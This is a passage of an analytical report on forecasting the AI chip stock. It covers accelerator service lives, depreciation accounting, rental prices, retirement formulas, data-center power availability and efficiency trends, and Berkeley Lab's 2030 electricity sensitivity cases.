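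A chip is used to train the largest AI models for only part of its service life. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Owners can then use the chips to train smaller models or run models for users.

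Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three years. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a policy analysis, predicts that this will shorten the time chips spend on frontier training. But they may not leave service any sooner, because they can move to running trained models, which takes far more chips than the frontier labs' largest training runs.

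A central estimate of about six years in service, with a range of four to eight, fits these fleets reasonably well. The low end matches the four-year life in one of Berkeley Lab's cases for 2030. The evidence suggests that fewer than 5% of chips fail each year, so service life probably depends more on when owners choose to replace working chips than on breakdowns.

### The depreciation dispute

The best-known argument about chip lifespans concerns profits. A company that buys a $40,000 chip and assumes it will last four years reports an expense of $10,000 a year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that doubling the assumed life to eight years halves the yearly expense and raises profits without any change to the chip.

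*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle commonly assumed in the past that servers would last three or four years, and now assume five or six. In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 US housing crash, called lengthening these assumed lives a common fraud. He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

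Cooper isn't persuaded by critics who see the different useful lives that Amazon and Meta assign to their equipment as evidence of manipulation. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly give the same server different lives. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. The two companies may simply have different replacement plans.

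Resale value also makes the choice of useful life matter less than it seems. Suppose one company plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, and another plans to keep the same chip for five years until it is worthless. Both should report an expense of $8,000 a year. Mistakes eventually appear in the accounts, because a company that retires equipment early has to report a loss. Amazon recorded charges of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early, which is one of the few public signs that a large cloud company has retired hardware ahead of schedule.

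Other replies to Burry concern the usefulness of old chips. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarizes a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro argued that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that demand for running models would keep old chips in use, and that Chinese buyers would take chips that American firms no longer wanted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about software in November 2026.

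These replies are good evidence that old chips will stay in service, but they don't settle whether the companies' accounts are right. Rajgopal notes that a chip can keep working after it has lost most of its economic value. Even if companies have overstated their profits by $176 billion, their chips will keep running, so Burry's argument is of limited use in forecasting compute.

The dispute could still affect the future stock of chips through investment. If companies shortened the accounting lives of their chips, they would report lower profits, and investors might provide less money for new ones. A forecaster should model that as lower shipments, since the accounting change would give companies no reason to retire existing chips sooner. Using a five-year accounting life from a company's annual report as the service life in a supply model would be a mistake.

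### Rental prices as evidence of economic life

An owner with spare power has a reason to keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter, because the owner has already paid it. Rental prices therefore help show whether old chips are close to economic retirement.

In late 2025, falling rental prices suggested that AI chips might have short service lives. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reported that H100 rents had fallen about 70% from a peak of more than $8 an hour. By December 17, 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Nvidia had argued that strong demand for used chips justified long accounting lives. Princeton CITP replied that each new generation would enter the market in large numbers faster than buyers could absorb the old one. It concluded that rents had already dropped to operating cost plus a small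 margin, and that H100s would become uneconomic in power-constrained data centers once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were plentiful.

H100 rents have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour on a transaction index, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction price is 30% above the December 2025 figure, but the two come from different indexes and may not be exactly comparable. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 rents rose again in the week to November 28.

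Rents for older chips rose while Blackwell chips were spreading, the opposite of what Princeton CITP expected. The likely reason is the compute shortage that Epoch AI described in 2026, since customers who can't get a new chip will pay for an old one. A glut could reverse the increase, so rents in late 2026 are weak evidence about the 2030s.

Rents are also far above the cost of electricity. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with facility overhead, so at an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour. Staff, repairs and space add to the running cost. Still, the rent would have to fall a long way before an owner with spare power would switch off a working H100.

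New chips rent for more per unit of computing capacity than older ones. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, or about $3.80 per H100-equivalent. That is almost 40% more than the October price of an H100. Customers may be paying for the B200's larger memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

### How much service life changes the stock

A short formula shows how strongly the effect of service life depends on growth in shipments. Suppose that every chip stays in service for exactly L years and that shipments, in H100-equivalents, grow by a factor of G each year. If makers ship S this year, they shipped S/G last year, S/G² the year before, and so on. The stock is the sum of the last L years of shipments:

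stock = S × (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + … + 1/G^(L−1))

This series has a simple sum:

stock = shipments × (1 − G^−L) / (1 − 1/G)

When shipments don't grow, G equals 1 and the second formula would divide by zero. The first formula still works and gives a stock of S × L.

The term G^−L is the share of all computing capacity ever shipped that has already retired. At 2.5-fold growth and a four-year service life, that share is only 2.6%, so a longer life can add at most about 2.6% to the stock. At 1.2-fold growth and the same service life, the share is 48%, so a longer life can add much more.

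The table gives the stock as a multiple of one year's shipments. The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in computing capacity sold. The 1.46-fold rate lies between the wafer-limited and flat-spending rates discussed earlier.

| Yearly growth in shipments | 2-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life | Gain from 4 to 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 2% |
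| 1.46-fold | 1.68 | 2.48 | 2.85 | 3.02 | 15% |
| 1.2-fold | 1.83 | 3.11 | 3.99 | 4.60 | 28% |
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 50% |

At today's growth rate, a forecaster doesn't need to choose between a four-year and a six-year chip life, because the choice changes the stock by only about 2%, much less than the uncertainty in the sales data. If the unnamed architect were right and chips lasted only two years, the stock would be 14% smaller than with a four-year life. By the 2030s, growth will probably have slowed, and the choice between four and six years could change the stock by 15–28%.

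The V100 illustrates why retirement has mattered so little until now. Epoch AI estimates that the V100's generation provided 96% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2019 and only 2% at the end of 2024. Its share fell mainly because buyers added so many newer chips. Failures had little effect, since the generation's total capacity fell by only about a quarter from its peak.

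Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that failures had removed 7% of installed compute, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. The formula gives 1% for a five-year life at 2.5-fold growth. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes that lifetimes follow a bell curve, so some chips fail well before the average age. Early failures have a large effect in a fast-growing fleet because most of the chips are young.

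### A fixed life or a constant retirement rate

Some models retire a constant percentage of the stock each year instead of giving every chip the same life. *GATE*, with its rate of 0.3 a year, is one of them. If owners retire a share d of their chips each year, the sum becomes:

stock = shipments × G / (G − 1 + d)

A retirement rate of 25% a year gives an average life of four years. It produces the same stock of chips as a fixed four-year life when shipments are flat, but not when they are growing.

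| Yearly growth in shipments | Fixed 4-year life | 25% retired each year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.62 | 1.43 | −12% |
| 1.46-fold | 2.48 | 2.06 | −17% |
| 1.2-fold | 3.11 | 2.67 | −14% |
| None | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The constant retirement rate gives a smaller stock because it removes a quarter of last year's chips as well as a quarter of the older ones, and last year's chips are a large part of a growing fleet. At 2.5-fold growth, switching between the two methods changes the stock more than extending chip life from four years to six does.

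A fixed service life fits the evidence better than a constant retirement rate. Delta's operators replaced less than 1% of their chips a year, and Oak Ridge shut down Titan and Summit at the end of their lives instead of removing a quarter of their chips each year. A constant rate suits random failures, which can happen at any age. A reasonable model would combine a failure rate of 1–4% a year with economic retirement at around six years, spread over a few years because owners don't all replace their chips at the same age.

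If every chip has the same service life, a jump in shipments causes a jump in retirements years later. About 13 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2025, and with a six-year life they would all retire in 2031. If the stock had reached 500 million by then, the loss would be less than 3%. The much larger numbers of chips shipped in the late 2020s will be harder to replace if growth has slowed by the time they retire.

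### When shipments stop

Service life becomes the most important input if new chips stop arriving. The next table shows what share of a fleet built up at 1.46-fold yearly growth would still be in service after shipments fell to zero.

| Years without shipments | 4-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 40% | 76% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 59% | 82% |

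Three years after shipments stop, 40% of the stock remains if chips last four years, and 89% remains if they last eight. The fleet with the eight-year life was only 22% larger than the fleet with the four-year life before shipments stopped. Three years later it is 2.7 times as large, because the fleet with the four-year life has lost three of its four yearly batches, including the second largest.

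A complete halt is unlikely, but the destruction of TSMC's most advanced factories could come close to one. The conclusion that service life hardly matters at 2.5-fold growth doesn't apply to forecasts that include such a disaster.

The 40% is probably too pessimistic. Owners retire most working chips because they can buy better ones, and in a shortage they would keep the old chips. They could also repair broken servers with parts from others. After a halt in shipments, chips would therefore stay in service until they physically failed, which can take six to eight years or more, judging by Titan and Google's TPUs.

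### When scarce power makes early replacement worthwhile

A shortage of power leads operators to retire chips sooner. When a data center has no spare power, a working old chip takes up power that a newer chip could use to do more calculations. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s.

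The owner has to weigh the extra revenue against the cost of the new chips. Suppose that an H100-equivalent of computing capacity earns R dollars a year, whichever chip provides it, and that new capacity costs C dollars a year per H100-equivalent. The old chips are already paid for. Replacement pays if a kilowatt spent on new chips earns more, after their cost, than a kilowatt spent on old ones:

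(R − C) / power per new H100-equivalent > R / power per old H100-equivalent

This simplifies to:

R > C / (1 − new power / old power)

For example, suppose an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts and newer chips need 0.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as Dean projects for 2027. Spreading Dean's cost of $25,000 per H100-equivalent over five years gives C = $5,000. Replacement then pays if an H100-equivalent earns more than about $8,200 a year, or 94 cents an hour if it is rented out all year.

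At the October 2026 H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, a megawatt would earn about twice as much running newer chips as running H100s. It can run about 714 H100s, which would earn $17 million a year, or newer chips equivalent to about 1,818 H100s, which would earn about $34 million after subtracting the cost of the new chips. The calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the owner can rent out every chip all year at the same price. Rents would fall if many owners expanded their capacity at once.

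A smaller improvement in efficiency makes replacement much harder to justify. If new chips needed 80% as much power as old ones, R would have to be at least five times C. An owner would then usually wait for a better generation.

Early replacement also requires that new chips be available and that power be a tighter limit than chip supply. When chips are scarce, an owner can put each new one in an empty slot and keep the old chips running, which may be why AWS still has its A100s. Rajgopal notes that new chips may also need different power and cooling equipment, so an owner can't always put them where the old ones were.

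Owners may sell the displaced chips to companies in regions with spare power, where the chips can run for several more years and so remain in the world's stock. Princeton CITP doubts that there are enough such buyers, because they also need data centers to put the chips in. Resale has had little effect on the total so far. Epoch AI estimated that if owners sold their chips after three years, second-hand chips would make up less than one-twelfth of Nvidia's computing capacity, because the stock had grown about 12-fold in that time.

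A longer service life usually raises a forecast of running compute, but it can lower the forecast when power is limited and newer chips use it more efficiently. Suppose the world has 14 gigawatts for AI, with half the power running H100s and half running newer chips that need 0.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The total is 17.7 million H100-equivalents. If owners retired all the H100s early and replaced them with the newer chips, the same power would run 25.5 million, or 44% more.

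A model that fixes service life at six years in every scenario will count inefficient chips as running in years when owners would have replaced them, and count useful chips as retired in years when no replacements are available. A better model would assume that owners replace chips early when power is the binding limit and keep them longer when chip supply is. This requires an estimate of how much power AI data centers will have each year.

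## Energy availability: from grid power to running chips

The capacities of power plants, grid connections and data centers are all measured in gigawatts, but only part of that power reaches the accelerators. A forecaster who estimates the number of chips by dividing the wrong capacity by the power of one chip can easily be off by a factor of two.

### From the grid connection to the accelerator

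Electricity travels from a power plant over transmission lines to the data center's grid connection, where transformers lower its voltage. Inside the building, cooling systems use some of it and power equipment loses some as heat. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity consumption divided by that of its computing equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large cloud sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones.

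Accelerators share the remaining power with ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Facility overhead also counts this other equipment, so it is larger than PUE. The table shows how one megawatt is divided at a site full of H100s with a PUE of 1.2, based on two overhead factors published by Epoch AI.

| Where the megawatt goes | Overhead factor of 2 | Overhead factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
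| Cooling and power distribution | 167 kW | 167 kW |
| Other computing equipment | 333 kW | 433 kW |
| Accelerators | 500 kW | 400 kW |
| H100s the site can run | 714 | 571 |

In both columns, the other computing equipment uses at least twice as much power as cooling and distribution. Better cooling can therefore free only a little power for chips. The IEA expects average global PUE to fall from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.21 in 2035, which would let the same power run about 14% more equipment.

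### The power-limited stock

The formula for the power-limited stock is:

power-limited stock = AI power / (accelerator power per H100-equivalent × facility overhead)

AI power here means the most that AI data centers can draw at their busiest, including cooling and everything else on site.

The 1.4 kilowatts per H100 is based on Epoch AI's factor of about 2. Epoch AI separately estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. That estimate used a factor of 2.5, taken from a data center with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers. It works out to 1.5 kilowatts for each of 20 million H100-equivalents, including 0.6 kilowatts for the accelerators. A factor of 2 would lower the totals to 24 gigawatts and 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

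At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100 gigawatts would run 67 million H100-equivalents; at 1.2 kilowatts, it would run 83 million, a quarter more. Mixing the two factors causes a different error, because the 30 gigawatts already include the factor of 2.5. Dividing them by 1.2 kilowatts gives 25 million H100-equivalents, 5 million more than makers had sold.

Rated power is also a maximum. Chips at a site rarely all reach it at once, so an operator who caps their power draw at busy moments could install more chips than the formula allows.

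### From terawatt-hours to grid connections

Most energy outlooks give annual consumption, which a forecaster has to convert into gigawatts. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, projected that US data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. They converted this into grid connections in two steps:

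1. Dividing 649 terawatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 74 gigawatts.
2. If data centers use 50% of their connection capacity on average, they need connections for 148 gigawatts.

Data centers leave capacity unused because they install backup equipment and take parts of the site offline for maintenance. Smith and colleagues warn that the 50% figure is based on little documentation and that operators are trying to use more of their capacity. The IEA cites measurements by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit, in which large cloud sites used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity and smaller shared sites used 57%. At 75%, the same 649 terawatt-hours would require only 99 gigawatts of grid connections.

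The 148 gigawatts include capacity for conventional servers, and about half of the capacity is unused on average, so the figure is not the AI power in the formula. It also doesn't measure how many power plants the US must build, because some sites will generate their own electricity and existing plants can serve part of the load.

Similar-looking figures from different organizations can also measure different things. EPRI (2026) gives a range of 45 to 94 gigawatts for US data centers in 2030, which matches its own energy projections only if the gigawatts are close to average draw. The range is therefore better compared with Berkeley Lab's average of 74 gigawatts, which is well inside it, than with Berkeley Lab's higher figure of 148.

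### The main outlooks

The IEA publishes the most detailed global outlook, with four cases: a Base Case, a Lift-Off Case with faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems, a High Efficiency Case, and a Headwinds Case with slower adoption and more delays. The table compares the 2035 figures in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, with those in the April 2026 report. The figures are in terawatt-hours and cover all data centers, which used about 485 TWh in 2025.

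| Case | 2030, from the 2026 report | 2035, from the 2025 report | 2035, from the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 833 | about 700 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | about 970 | 1,013 |
| Base | 945 | about 1,200 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | over 1,700 | 1,637 |

The Base Case barely changed in a year, but the lowest case rose by about a third. One passage of the 2026 report still gives the old range of 700 to 1,700 for 2035, so the report's data table is the better source for forecasts. The IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory. It thinks that equipment shortages make very fast growth before 2030 less likely and that demand could exceed its cases after 2030.

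These outlooks estimate how much electricity data centers will use, not how much they could get. The IEA and Berkeley Lab both start from forecasts of server shipments and multiply by the power of each server. In the IEA's Base Case, AI-focused data centers use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, and the number of accelerators shipped each year grows only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. If these data centers average 60% of their peak draw and the power needed per H100-equivalent falls to 0.4 kilowatts, they would hold about 220 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Using this figure as a power limit on a separate forecast of chip shipments would be circular, because it mostly restates the IEA's own chip forecast.

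EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) instead counts data center projects. Its low scenario for 2030 includes most US projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario includes all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. Across these scenarios, data centers would use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 9–17% of US electricity. EPRI stops at 2030 because later demand will depend on projects that developers have yet to announce.

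Berkeley Lab's figure of 649 terawatt-hours falls within EPRI's range, but the IEA expects only 426 terawatt-hours for the US. Smith and colleagues use much the same method as the IEA and attribute the gap between them to different assumptions about server and accelerator shipments.

Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* covers the latest ten-year assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the region's grids. The assessment projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts from 2026 to 2035. The previous year's assessment projected growth of 132 gigawatts. According to Utility Dive, new data centers account for most of the increase. In testimony on the assessment, Robb (2026) said that 13 of 23 areas face challenges securing enough supply over the decade, and that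 new power plants and transmission lines lag behind what data centers need.

Few outlooks reach 2040, but the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects energy use to 2050. The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that US data center servers will use 446 to 818 terawatt-hours in 2050. The EIA assumed that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040, according to the American Public Power Association, and until 2050 in its high case, according to Utility Dive. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, described the outlook as "not a set of predictions".

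The EIA's range leaves out cooling, storage and networking. The IEA estimates that servers use about 60% of a modern data center's electricity. At that share, the EIA's range would mean roughly 740 to 1,360 terawatt-hours for whole data centers. The low end, for 2050, is only about 15% above Berkeley Lab's figure for 2030.

A world figure for 2040 therefore requires extrapolation. As an illustration, if each IEA case kept its 2030–2035 growth rate for five more years, data centers would use between about 1,070 terawatt-hours (Headwinds) and 2,660 (Lift-Off) in 2040, a 2.5-fold difference. Other users will also want the new electricity. In EPRI's medium projection, US electric vehicles use more power than data centers by 2036, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Harnessing Large Load Growth*.

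### Connection queues, transformers and turbines

Developers can build a data center faster than utilities can connect it. The IEA gives these waiting times:

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection, in many places | 5–10 years |

New transmission lines typically take about ten years in the US, according to Epoch AI.

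Queues for grid connections are long partly because developers apply for more sites than they will build. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, and about three-quarters of the 2024 total came from data centers. A forecast that counted the whole queue as future load would put Texas's peak demand at almost four times its record of 85 gigawatts. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to go ahead, and grid operators now ask applicants for larger deposits and proof that they are ready to build.

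Turbine makers can produce about 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, which buyers in many countries compete for. In 2025, US buyers ordered roughly 54 gigawatts, about 10% of it to power data centers directly. Manufacturers are adding capacity, but a data center developer who ordered a turbine in late 2026 might not receive it until 2031.

Some developers avoid the connection queue by generating power on site, mostly from gas. A single turbine is available only 85–95% of the time, so a one-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to match the reliability of the grid. A data center's power demand can also change faster than turbines can respond, so batteries have to cover the difference. In one case cited by the IEA, a group of AI servers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical fast-starting turbine can change its output by only about half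 its capacity in a minute.

US developers have announced many more on-site power plants than they have started building. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned capacity and found that developers had not started building 75% of it in February 2026. The IEA projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 gigawatts of data center demand after allowing for backup turbines. On-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in US data center capacity.

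### Has power held chips back?

In late 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that a shortage of finished buildings with power had replaced the shortage of chips as the company's problem, leaving it with chips it could not plug in. The IEA describes electricity as a binding constraint in some areas. It also cites a count of 20 US data center projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

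Both pieces of evidence concern more than electricity. Nadella's complaint also covered the pace of construction, and people opposed the delayed projects because of local environmental effects and energy prices. A company can run short of powered buildings in a given quarter even when there is no worldwide shortage of power.

The main argument that developers can get power is that it costs less than the chips it runs. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants and buying fuel for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of H100s. It expected the added cost to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were becoming cheaper faster than they were becoming more energy-efficient. It concluded that developers could afford very large power supplies, though going beyond about 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

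More recent prices support that conclusion. The IEA puts the cost of an AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, and that of gas turbines at $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Even with the backup turbines, on-site generation would add only about 4–11% to the cost of the data center. Less reliable turbines can push the cost of on-site electricity to about $200 per megawatt-hour, while grid power is available for $60 in some US states. Even at $200, an H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts would use only 28 cents of electricity an hour, about a tenth of its October 2026 rent.

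Such calculations show that developers would pay for power, but not how soon they could get it. Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chip production did, because grid connections and transmission projects were slow. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. If past trends continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. They noted that developers could split a training run across several sites instead.

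Since then, developers appear to have found power faster than forecasters expected. In 2024, Epoch AI used projections from utilities and analysts to estimate that about 30 gigawatts would be available for AI in the US by 2030. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips already needed about 30 gigawatts. If three-quarters of them were in the US, as Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, the US chips needed more than 22 gigawatts. Not all of those chips were running, but the US had probably already come most of the way to the 2030 estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the power capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

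Chips were scarce in the same period. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Smith and colleagues say the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, limits the accelerator market. Buyers would have had little reason to bid up prices so far if most new chips lacked a powered site, although some may have bought early for sites still under construction.

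Power shortages therefore seem to have delayed the use of some chips without determining the worldwide total. A forecasting model for the late 2020s can represent this as a longer delay between a chip's sale and its operation. In the 2030s, power could become a lasting limit if chipmakers expand faster than utilities. NERC's warnings about the next decade support this possibility, but the IEA expects today's physical constraints to ease after 2030.

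### Compute per watt

Small differences in how fast chip efficiency improves have a large effect by 2040. If compute per watt improves by 20% a year, it rises 13-fold in 14 years. At 40% a year, it rises 111-fold, almost nine times as much.

The next table gives the power-limited stock in 2040, in billions of H100-equivalents. The figures are illustrative and assume a fleet average of 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2026.

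| AI power in 2040 | 20% yearly gain | 30% yearly gain | 40% yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 0.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 200 GW | 1.7 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 400 GW | 3.4 | 10.5 | 29.6 |

In 2040, the world could run more than twice as many H100-equivalents on 100 gigawatts if efficiency improves 40% a year as on 400 gigawatts if it improves 20% a year. The extrapolated IEA cases for electricity differ by only a factor of 2.5 in that year, so uncertainty about efficiency could easily outweigh uncertainty about electricity.

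Most measurements of past improvement fall between 28% and 40% a year:

- Epoch AI found that the peak speed per watt of GPUs used for AI training improved by about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024.
- Pilz and colleagues found a 34% yearly gain for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, almost all of it from better chips.
- The IEA found gains of roughly 30–40% a year for leading AI chips over the past decade.

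Recent data on the largest data centers suggest a similar or slightly faster rate. Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power doubles every ten months, which implies that compute per watt improves by about 43% a year. Both trends start in 2024 and include sites planned through 2028, so they are weaker evidence than the longer series.

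The IEA says efficiency gains are already slowing because chipmakers find it harder to shrink transistors. Moving data between chips and memory also accounts for a growing share of the electricity that AI systems use, so more efficient arithmetic saves less than it once did. Designers can still improve efficiency by building chips for narrower tasks and arranging work so that less data has to move. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with EPRI, projects that efficiency will keep improving through 2030, but its projection ends ten years before 2040.

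If compute per watt improved by 35% a year for five years and then by 15% a year for nine, the total gain would be about 16-fold, compared with 67-fold at 35% throughout. A forecaster who extends the measured trend to 2040 could therefore overstate the power-limited stock about fourfold if improvement slows after 2030.

These trends describe new chips, but the formula uses the average efficiency of all running chips. If the average chip is two years old and efficiency improves by 30% a year, the fleet does about 40% less work per watt than the newest chips. Replacing old chips early narrows the gap.

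### Epoch AI's 24-fold power saving

Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast relied heavily on efficiency. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per H100, including overhead, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large, so without any savings it would need 135 gigawatts. Epoch AI divided this by 24 to account for expected savings, which gave about 6 gigawatts in 2030.

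The factor of 24 combines three savings:

| Source of the saving | Assumption | Factor | Does it raise the power-limited stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | Improves by 28% a year | 4 | Yes |
| Number format | Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit | 2 | No |
| Longer training runs | Duration grows by 20% a year | 3 | No |

A longer training run needs less power because it spreads the same work over more days. But running longer doesn't let the world run more chips, since the chips would otherwise be used for something else on those days. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't raise the stock either, because an H100 still counts as one H100-equivalent.

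Only the fourfold gain in chip efficiency therefore applies to the power-limited stock. Using 24 instead would overstate the stock by a factor of six. This matters for the *Supply Capacity Model*, which draws on the 24-fold figure.

The assumption that training runs will get longer now looks the weakest of the three. In its later work with EPRI, Epoch AI expects growth in training duration to slow because longer runs delay the use of better methods and hardware. If runs stayed at 72 days and the other two savings still occurred, the 2030 run would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. Epoch AI and EPRI more recently forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

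## Berkeley Lab's sensitivity cases for 2030

In a one-at-a-time test, a forecaster changes one input, keeps the others at their base values and reruns the model to see how much that input matters. Smith and colleagues ran several of these tests in the June 2026 report that projected 649 terawatt-hours of US data center electricity use in 2030. They tested shipments, service life, idle power and utilization, most of which also go into a compute forecast. But their results are in terawatt-hours, and a change that increases electricity use doesn't necessarily increase computing.

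### How the model works

The 649 terawatt-hours are the reference case, which Smith and colleagues build up from individual pieces of equipment:

1. They take shipment forecasts from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Accelerator shipments rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. They divide the accelerators among servers. By 2030, US data centers receive 4.4 million servers with accelerators a year, up from 1.5 million in 2024.
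3. They add up the last five years of shipments, because they assume that each of these servers runs for five years.
4. They multiply the number of servers by their average power and by the hours in a year.
5. They add storage and networking equipment, then multiply by PUE to account for cooling and power losses.

In the reference case, AI servers use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030. They also need cooling, so about three-quarters of the total depends on them. A 10% change in their electricity use therefore changes the total by about 7%.

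### The cases and their results

| Case | Change from the reference case | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 | – |
| Fewer accelerators | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips shipped | 578 | −10.8% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips shipped | 664 | +2.4% |
| Shorter life | Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Higher inference energy | Idle power is 30% of rated power instead of 20%, and inference servers are 30% utilized instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% |
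| Combined low | Every input at its lowest value | 521 | −19.6% |
| Combined high | Every input at its highest value | 843 | +29.9% |

Each case reflects a doubt about the data. IDC had been lowering its forecasts of chip numbers, and some of the chips it assigns to the US may go abroad. Omdia, another research firm, expects many more custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, than IDC does. The four-year lifetime was chosen partly because of the unnamed architect's claim that GPUs last one to three years, which is weak evidence. Industry experts also told Smith and colleagues that idle AI servers may draw more power than they do in laboratory measurements.

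### Why idle power has the largest effect

Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power from the time it spends working and the time it spends idle:

average power = rated power × (0.7 × utilization + idle fraction × (1 − utilization))

The 0.7 means that a busy server draws 70% of its rated power. In its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that H100 servers drew roughly three-quarters of their rated power during training. The lab chose a slightly lower figure because some commercial work is less intensive.

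Inference servers are idle most of the time because operators need enough of them for the hours when demand peaks. Smith and colleagues assume 20% utilization for inference and 80% for training in 2030. Inference accounts for about 80% of AI server power by then, so average utilization is 32%. The formula gives:

- **Reference case:** 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 36% of rated power
- **Higher inference energy:** 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 46% of rated power

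The second figure is 28% higher than the first, which matches the increase Smith and colleagues report. Raising idle power alone would add 19%, and raising utilization alone would add 11%.

The evidence on idle power is mixed. Brookhaven National Laboratory measured an H100 server drawing about 18% of its rated power when idle, and a hardware architect at a major chipmaker supported the 20% assumption. Other experts suggested idle power could reach 50% in commercial data centers, because operators keep servers in a more active state so they respond faster. If inference servers idled at 50%, total electricity use would be about 900 terawatt-hours under the formula, more than in the combined high case.

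### Why the ranking changes for compute

The higher inference energy case raises both idle power and utilization, so its 20.6% result doesn't show how much each one matters. Higher idle power adds no compute because the extra electricity goes to idle servers. Raising average utilization from 32% to 40% gets 25% more work from the same chips and uses only 11% more electricity.

Smith and colleagues count a server as almost fully utilized during active training, even though its chips may reach only 40% of their peak arithmetic speed. The 32% therefore shouldn't go directly into the formula for usable compute.

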